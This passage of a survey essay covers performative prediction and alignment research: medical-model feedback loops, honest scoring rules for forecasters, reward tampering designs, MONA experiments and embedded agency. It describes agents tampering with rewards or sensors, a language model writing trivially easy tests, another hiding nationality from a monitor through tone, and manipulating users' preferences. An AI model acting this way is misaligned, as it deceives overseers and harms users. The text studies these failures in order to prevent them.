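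Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on whom the doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities for a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which the earlier policy was the same for everyone:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients with a good predicted outcome | everyone | harm | benefit |
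| patients with a good predicted outcome | no one | benefit | harm |
| patients at high predicted risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| patients at high predicted risk | no one | harm | benefit |

The last row covers many preventive drugs. If doctors start giving a drug to high-risk patients and it works, those patients become more like everyone else, and the model becomes less able to tell them apart. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had dropped would end a policy that helped.

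Calibration, the other usual check, is no safer. A model is calibrated if, say, 70% of the patients with a prediction of 70% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. If the prediction for a group was right at both times, the group's survival can't have changed, so either the doctors treated the group as before or the treatment has no effect on it. In the radiotherapy example, the model's prediction of 50% for fast tumours is wrong after deployment. If the centre retrains the model, the prediction drops to 30% and the model is calibrated again, which removes the only sign of trouble while the patients still don't get the therapy.

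The theorems assume a yes-or-no treatment, a cutoff, and an unchanged mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, so their work doesn't establish how often such harm occurs, but their simulations produced it with moderate treatment effects, sometimes with an AUC increase of more than 0.1. The conditions for it exist in practice. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

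The harm can also grow over time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses to put patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines improved, some of those patients would benefit from them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would help where some doctors never saw the prediction or treated the patient despite it, but in a hospital where every doctor follows the cutoff, it would leave almost no data to learn from.

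Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly selects the caregivers who can use the model and compares outcomes between the two groups of patients. They found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI mostly concerned predictive performance. *From algorithms to action* criticises the same emphasis in the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models.

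### Searching for the optimum

Even with the right loss, the best model is hard to find. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it once, fitting a new model to the resulting data, and seeing whether the two models are the same. To check whether it is optimal, the developer would need to know how every other model would perform on data that only deploying that other model would produce.

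One approach is to estimate the distribution map and optimise through it. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023), the developer deploys randomly chosen models, records the resulting data, fits a formula for how the data depend on the model, and minimises the performative risk that the formula implies. If the formula can express the true map, the result converges to the true optimum, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n examples.

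More data won't fix a wrong formula. Suppose the hospital tries predictions spread evenly from 0 to 100% and fits a straight line to the survival rates. The best fit is 0.228 + 0.504θ, although survival actually jumps from 20% to 60% at the cutoff. With the loss that adds deaths and squared error (w = 1), this line makes a prediction of 100% look optimal. The patients get their treatment, but the model overstates their chance of survival by 40 percentage points. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the apparent and true optimum in terms of how wrong the formula is. The bound requires either the true performative risk or the one implied by the formula to be strongly convex, and in practice the developer can check only the implied one.

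Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that models the outcome using the prediction as an additional input. If the prediction is a smooth function of the patient's features, the method can't separate the prediction's effect from theirs. Randomising the predictions solves this problem. Using predictions that take only a few values can sometimes solve it too, because nearly identical patients can then receive different predictions.

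A second approach follows the slope of the performative risk downhill. The slope has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ∇ℓ(z; θ) + E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p_θ(z)],

where p_θ is the probability density of the data under model θ. Ordinary retraining uses only the first part. The second describes how the data shift, and it's unknown, so developers estimate the slope by deploying slightly different models and comparing their losses. This finds the global optimum if the performative risk is convex. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that it is when ρ, the ratio that has to be below 1 for retraining to converge, is at most ½ and the map satisfies a further condition called mixture dominance. Roughly, if a developer averages the parameters of two models, no fixed model may have a higher loss on the resulting data than on an even mix of the two original datasets. The hospital's performative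 risk has a separate low point on each side of the cutoff, so small steps from 60% would never find 20%. With squared error as the loss, that would save 400 lives per 1,000 patients.

Bandit methods explore more widely and don't need convexity. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022), the developer uses the data from each deployment to calculate how every other model would have done on that data. If the developer knows the sensitivity, they can bound how far each model's true performative risk is from that figure, and so rule out many bad models without deploying them. In the worst case, though, the average shortfall after T deployments still shrinks only as T^(−1/(d+2)) for a model with d parameters. With d = 10, reducing it to 0.1 would take about a trillion deployments, ignoring constants.

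All of these methods learn by deploying models that may be bad. On a page of videos this may reduce clicks, but in the hospital it means withholding an effective treatment from some patients to see how many die without it.

### Optimising through people's reactions

A learner that seeks the performative optimum may get there by steering people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate steering from learning with an identity. If φ is the model now in use, and Risk(θ, Q) is the loss of θ on the distribution Q, then

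PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning lowers the first term, and steering lowers the bracketed term. Suppose the hospital predicts 60% and considers switching to 20%. On its current patients, the new prediction would have a squared error of 0.40, much worse than the present 0.24. Deploying it would then lower the error from 0.40 to 0.16, and the whole improvement would come from patients dying more predictably.

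A steering optimum can even be a false prediction. In a variation on an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster announces a chance q of heads, between 50% and 100%, and the true chance is 0.6 + 0.6(q − 0.5). Since ρ is 0.6, retraining converges to a stable forecast of 75%, which is accurate and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. Announcing 100% makes the true chance 90%, so the forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points, but its expected squared error is only 0.1. The forecaster does better by exaggerating because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

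Supporters of performative optimisation can answer that steering is sometimes the purpose. A school that predicts which students will drop out wants to keep them enrolled, and a hospital that raises survival from 20% to 60% is also steering. This is a good answer when the loss measures what the designers want. When it doesn't, optimising through people's reactions also exploits the difference. If the hospital counts only deaths within 30 days, for example, the optimal system may favour treatments that postpone deaths to day 31.

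How much a firm can gain by steering its participants depends on how much influence it has over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in its participants' data through the actions open to it. Under certain conditions, the most that steering can add to the firm's performance is proportional to this power. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power and two competing firms with interchangeable services have none, though real platforms are seldom interchangeable.

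### Paying a forecaster to be honest

The exaggerating forecaster is also a problem for AI safety. Some researchers have proposed building "oracle" AI systems, which make predictions but don't act. A natural way to train one is with a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the forecaster the highest expected score only for reporting its true beliefs. Examples include squared error (with the sign reversed) and the logarithmic score used to train language models. But that guarantee depends on the report not affecting the outcome.

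Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped this assumption. If f(p) is what the forecaster believes after reporting p, a report is honest when p = f(p). They proved that, for a smooth scoring rule and a smooth f drawn at random from a broad class, the report with the highest expected score is almost never honest, unless it puts the probability of some outcome at 0 or 1. If the outcome probabilities stayed fixed, an honest report would maximize the expected score, so a tiny lie would barely lower it. But the lie also shifts those probabilities slightly, which usually changes the expected score by an amount proportional to the lie, so a small lie in the right direction raises the expected score.

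The prediction that earns the best score can be far from the true probability. If each percentage point of predicted probability moves the true probability by half a point, the gap between them can approach 25 percentage points under squared-error scoring. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring prediction and the true probabilities was 0.10.

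For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the error as small as desired, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules make the stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability. If the true probability moves by at most as much as the report, and the tolerated error is 0.01 on their scale, accuracy near a probability of ⅔ must matter about 130,000 times as much as accuracy near ½. They prove that the stakes must grow exponentially under any rule that works. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

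Even a forecaster whose reports are almost honest may prefer one honest report to another. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react to the prediction. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate once they reacted. With an exponential scoring rule that gives higher scores to higher probabilities, the wording of the question would help determine whether the run happens. The rule would favour forecasting a 90% chance of a run if the AI is asked whether the run will happen, but a 10% chance if it is asked whether the bank will be safe.

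*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) added audits to a model with two outcomes and found a simple class of rules under which the forecaster gains nothing from manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues instead propose returning to stability and training the forecaster on outcomes as if its report had no effect on them. Its reports are then honest at the stable point, but which honest report it reaches depends on where training started. In the hospital, that report could again be 20%.

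### Forecasting what each action would do

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, argue that the forecaster should give two predictions, one for survival with the treatment and one for survival without it. The correct predictions are 60% and 20%, whatever the doctors do with them. This works if the forecast affects survival only through the treatment decision. If patients who hear a low number also stop eating, or nurses check on them less often, the forecast has to be conditional on those reactions too. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when the forecaster knows only which variables can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the variables it is conditional on.

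Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because the forecaster can influence which of its forecasts is tested. Suppose it falsely predicts that only 10% of treated patients would survive. The doctors then withhold the treatment, and 20% of patients survive. The false forecast is never tested, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16 instead of the 0.24 it would get by forecasting honestly. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail to prevent this, and they propose two remedies.

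The first is to reward the forecaster for the decision-maker's welfare plus a suitably scaled accuracy score, much like the hospital's combined loss. This requires someone to define welfare. The second is to score only the distance between the forecast and the true distribution, leaving out how unpredictable the outcome is. For two similar patients with the same forecast θ and independent outcomes y and y′, the product (θ − y)(θ − y′) equals (θ − p)² on average, where p is the true probability. An accurate forecast then scores zero whether 20% or 60% of patients survive. The forecaster no longer gains from deaths, but it has no incentive to prevent them either.

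*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition to get a similar effect without having to define welfare. Two forecasters each receive their own accuracy score minus the other's. If the outcome becomes more predictable, both accuracy scores rise equally, so neither forecaster gains. Suppose one forecaster claims that the treatment saves 10% of patients and the other truthfully says 60%. If the doctors act on the more favourable forecast for each option, they treat, and the liar scores worse because its expected squared error is 0.49, compared with 0.24 for its rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. In a small simulated environment, training on this objective also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

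The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two AI systems trained on the same hospital's records could have the same gap in their data. If no one in those records ever received the treatment, the records would give neither system much basis for predicting 60%.

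## The view that systems should have no incentive to use their influence

Proponents of the third view accept that a deployed system will have influence, but they want its training never to reward it for using that influence. A hospital's forecaster could still affect who gets treatment, for example, but it would not score better for making patients' deaths easier to predict.

Giving a system no incentive to use its influence is different from training it to leave people as they are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that people's preferences also change because of good arguments and evidence. A system that was rewarded for keeping preferences constant would have a reason to prevent such changes.

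### Drawing the incentives

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent can affect and how it might gain by doing so. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

A small diagram for the video site might cover two days. A square stands for Monday's recommendation. One arrow leads from the square to a diamond, which stands for Monday's watch time, and another leads to a circle, which stands for the visitor's tastes on Tuesday. A third arrow leads from the circle to a second diamond, which stands for Tuesday's watch time. The agent tries to maximise total watch time over the two days.

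*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Here a path runs from the recommendation through Tuesday's tastes to Tuesday's watch time, so the agent may gain by changing the visitor's tastes. If the designers train it on Monday's watch time alone, the second diamond disappears and the path stops at the tastes. The recommendation still changes the visitor's tastes, but the agent no longer gains from the change.

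The rule can show that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. The rule also depends on the designers drawing the right diagram. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the right nodes and arrows are often unclear. For instance, it is hard to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences.

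### Two ways to tamper with a reward

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward tampering with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. A program computes the reward as

θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either 1 or −1. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. A user in the grid corrects both numbers if the agent visits, but the agent can also flip them itself by standing on certain squares. An agent that simply maximises its reward sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything. This is tampering with the reward function.

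An agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs by feeding the program false information without changing the program itself. In a second version of the grid world, the program receives only the four squares in view of the agent's camera, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

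Exploiting a badly written reward function is different from both kinds of tampering. If the designers forgot to penalise collecting rocks, an agent that collects them hasn't tampered with anything, and a design that only prevents tampering won't stop it.

### Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

One protection against tampering with the reward function is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At time k it maximises

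R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …,

where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_k stands for the program's current settings. A standard agent would score each future state with the settings in force at that time, so it could gain by changing them. With the current settings, a plan that changes them scores no higher for doing so.

However, the agent's later actions will follow the later settings. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current settings, so that its later actions serve them too. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent can instead plan as if it would keep its current settings forever. This agent neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and Everitt and colleagues show that it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. But it also has no reason to protect the settings from accidental changes.

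Two other designs let the agent plan for corrections. In direct learning, the agent treats what the user wants as a hidden fact that it can't change, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Faking the feedback wouldn't change what the user wants. But the agent never observes what the user wants, so the designers have to specify how feedback relates to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

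In the counterfactual design, the agent maximises the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can learn to estimate that function from experience if the user's corrections work the same way in the real and imagined cases. It may still ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

Everitt and colleagues address input tampering by building on Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still predict what it would see without the picture, so its beliefs about the diamonds need not change. This works only if the reward program interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has made progress. In principle, designers could also base the reward on the whole history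 of actions and observations, and reward the agent only while it follows a policy known to do the task. But if they knew such a policy, they could usually just program it.

The proofs rest on different assumptions, and some leave an incentive in place:

| Design | Main assumptions | Incentive that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, anticipating later changes | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, reveals nothing about how the world works, and scores only states of the world | To preserve the current reward function |
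| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world | None to influence the reward function |
| Direct learning | Feedback affects the world and the reward only through the agent's actions, and reveals nothing about how the world works | To make feedback more informative |
| Counterfactual reward function | Same as in the first row | To make the actual reward function more informative about the imagined one |
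| Rewards based on beliefs, ignoring later changes | The reward function is fixed, and the agent's predictive model affects the world only through its actions | None to influence the predictive model |

These assumptions can fail in practice. If other people or systems can inspect an agent's reward function, for example, the agent may gain by changing that function to convince them that it will cooperate. An incentive to get better information can also be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

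Everitt and colleagues nevertheless prefer these designs to isolating or encrypting the reward program, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Removing the incentive should work however capable the agent is, as long as the assumptions hold.

### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its performance. But the incentive can stay hidden if the training method never connects the improvement to the behaviour that caused it, as when a site trains a recommender on one click at a time. A new training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

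They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now but raises it by a whole point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −½. The agent is trained to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation stands for any change to the environment that increases later reward.

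Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them, and cooperation often spread, especially in larger populations.

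Q-learning, a short-sighted method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed even without an outer loop. In three of the five runs shown, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly received 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −½ for defecting after defecting. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting, although defecting always earns half a point more in the current round.

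The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so if one learner cooperates, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most cases, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an outer step after every round.

Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive.

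A company can add an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it trains its recommender on the next click but keeps whichever version has the most watch time after three months. It is then selecting for long-term effects on visitors, and a proof about the next-click training doesn't cover that selection.

### Cutting the path through people's tastes

Designers can also let an agent plan ahead but leave certain effects out of its calculations. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs may be an example. The proposed agent scores each action as if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action, while everything else responds normally. On the video site, it would predict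 Tuesday's watch time using the tastes the visitor would have had under the default action.

In the paper's toy example, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path, for a reward of 1, or a short path, for a reward of 10. A person is blocking the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay there whatever it does, so it takes the long path. But if it occasionally acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, because it will use an opportunity that it had no incentive to create.

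The method sacrifices reward, and it also requires knowledge that designers generally can't get from experiments. No experiment can show how a visitor would react over several days if the page responded to one recommendation and their tastes responded to another. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of the environment are delicate and at least partly measure them.

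Farquhar and colleagues themselves raise the objection that removing an incentive doesn't remove the influence, and they demonstrate it in Krueger's simulated recommender. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Interests drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, and accurate recommendations increased the drift because they showed people the same topics more often. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommender more accurate.

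The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful when the agent has no incentive to cause them, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward program that can be isolated, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. But it would fail if the content a user found most interesting also radicalised them, because a recommender would show them that content even with no incentive to radicalise anyone. Judging whether the assumption holds on real platforms requires field evidence about how recommenders change their users.

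### Scoring only the predictions that no one reads

Designers can physically prevent a forecaster from influencing the outcomes it is scored on. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed withholding a random selection of forecasts from everyone and scoring the forecaster only on those. A forecast that no one reads can't affect the outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule again rewards honest forecasts.

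This slows learning, because a hospital that withholds 1% of its forecasts must make 100,000 of them to get 1,000 scored outcomes. The withheld forecasts also describe what happens when doctors don't see them, so if the doctors in the earlier example would treat no one without a forecast, the forecaster still learns to predict 20% survival.

The design is also unsuitable when people want to know what will happen after they read the forecast, such as whether a public warning will prevent a bank run. Withholding one patient's forecast may not be enough if forecasts for other patients have already changed how the doctors work.

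### When the person's own reward function changes

Designs for systems that learn what a user wants often assume that the user's wants stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its dynamic-reward MDP, θ describes everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that, after action a, the outside world moves from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can also score actions that the system takes when the person is in a different state of mind.

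In one example, Bob initially gives a score of 10 to each step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them once makes him a believer, who gives 100 to each further exposure and −100 to each step in which he is left alone. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so the highest-scoring policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist.

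Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a different problem. Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. If the system encouraged him, he would become one, but he would then dislike it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
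|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Do nothing | Do nothing |
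| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energetic and wants more nudges. Her example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Doing nothing may seem the safest choice for both men, but a rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise.

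Designers therefore have to either allow only influence that every version of the person would accept, which may leave the system with nothing useful to do, or judge which influence is legitimate and risk being wrong. Even the cautious option requires them to define what would happen without the system, which is difficult for something like a social media feed.

Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for other influence to increase reward. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, though, because it can also make a system ignore later harm. Clickbait gets more engagement today but makes visitors trust the site less later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

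### Short horizons with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get the safety of short horizons without making the agent's behaviour short-sighted. Their name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's actual consequences. Using a causal influence diagram, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer now.

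In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could easily pass. With MONA, the model received lower measured reward, but its code did better on tests it had not written.

In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's, although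 the figures were identical. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because doing so now raised the approval it received.

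MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either, such as hard-coding the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring.

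### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

A more basic objection is that a trained system may not be trying to get reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it during training. The resulting system may have habits or goals that earned reward, but not have reward itself as a goal. If the system never tried tampering during training, training never reinforced it, however much reward it would have earned.

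One run of the loan experiment supports this. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model could earn more by mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, and went on hiding it in the summary. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training, so it rarely received the reward for doing so.

The objection makes it less certain that a capable system will tamper whenever tampering would increase its reward. But it also weakens the case for removing incentives, because a system may tamper or manipulate for other reasons. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. Farquhar and colleagues' proof concerns only what the training rewards, and they acknowledge that a model whose developers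 have given it a "character" may pursue multi-step cheating that its training doesn't encourage.

Incentives still affect what systems learn. In the test-writing experiment, the models tried multi-step cheating under both methods, but only those trained the ordinary way learned to keep doing it. Removing the incentive can therefore make tampering less likely, but developers would still have to check the trained system for it.

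## The view that an agent cannot be separated from its environment

A causal influence diagram separates an agent's decisions from the rest of the world, but no clear line divides a real agent from its surroundings. Its program, its memory and the device that delivers its reward are physical things that people, accidents or the agent itself can alter. On the fourth view, modeling the agent as separate from its environment is itself the mistake.

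Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen, acting only through the controller, and able to hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and her choice of action is another fact about it. Laurent Orseau, who began building formal models of agents like Emmy with Mark Ring around 2011, makes the same point about software in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He says the world both contains an agent's program and computes it.

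### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation and a reward. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every computer program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards. It discards the programs that contradict its experience so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

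Suppose only two programs remain. In the first, 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the second, 12 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI's expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 for the right.

Under the logarithmic score, AIXI's total prediction loss exceeds that of any program on its list by at most about the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, the excess is at most about 100 bits in total, even after a billion observations.

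No computer could run AIXI, because no program can work out in general whether another program will ever produce an output. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, since a theory can be useful without being practical, but they object that AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than its world. AIXI's list includes only computable worlds, so none of them can contain AIXI, which is uncomputable.

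### What fails once the agent is inside

An embedded agent is a physical part of its environment, so it can't store a complete description of the world, because its memory is only one part of that world. Adding more of the world to the state can, in theory, make the rules fixed again, but it also makes the description longer. Even if the agent knew the laws of physics and the starting conditions, it couldn't calculate most of the consequences.

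The agent's detailed hypotheses may therefore all be false, and its beliefs may then never settle. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but can only consider a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Sooner or later there will have been 20 more heads than tails, and the agent will be more than 99.9% sure that the chance is 60%. Later it will be just as sure that the chance is 40%, and it will keep switching between these wrong answers forever. The bound on AIXI's prediction loss holds even if all its hypotheses are false, but Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well require a true one.

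The agent's model can also change what it describes. In one of their examples, a mapmaker has to draw the route of an unfinished road, but the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else. So no map can be right, just as no congestion forecast can be right if drivers always do the opposite of what it predicts.

Even comparing two actions becomes difficult. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own program well enough to predict that it will take the $10. Taking the $5 then has probability zero, so its expected result is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that relies on logical proofs can do worse. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove that taking the $10 would pay less. If it does take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because in logic a false condition implies anything. By Löb's theorem, a result about statements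 that refer to their own provability, the agent will find a proof of this statement if it searches long enough, and will then take the $5.

An embedded agent can't fully trust its memory either. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* describes an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same content after every unrewarded step. From the third step on, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses a different button from the one it pressed on the second step. An agent that always acts the same way when it has the same memory presses the same button forever and gets no reward. With two buttons, an agent that tosses a coin gets an average reward of ½.

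Some mistakes also end all further learning, because Emmy can die, whereas Alexei can restart his game. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents whose performance approaches the best possible in every environment of a broad class. Such agents have to keep trying everything unless their rewards stay close to the maximum forever. The paper proves that if they do keep trying everything, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible.

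For example, suppose an agent presses an unfamiliar button with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The chance that it hasn't pressed the button after 999 steps is 1 in 1,000, so if the button is fatal, the agent will almost certainly be dead by then. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the agent has a 50% chance of never pressing the button, even if the button is the best thing in its world.

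Finally, an environment that contains the agent's program can treat that program differently from others. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. No agent can therefore match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. This is an extreme failure of the independence assumption, although real environments seldom single out one agent this way.

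### An agent that can rewrite its own observations

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives only the result. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can learn what the box does.

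An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward that the agent expects in that case if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

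P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. If it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, so an agent that gets more reward from honest work has to be more confident.

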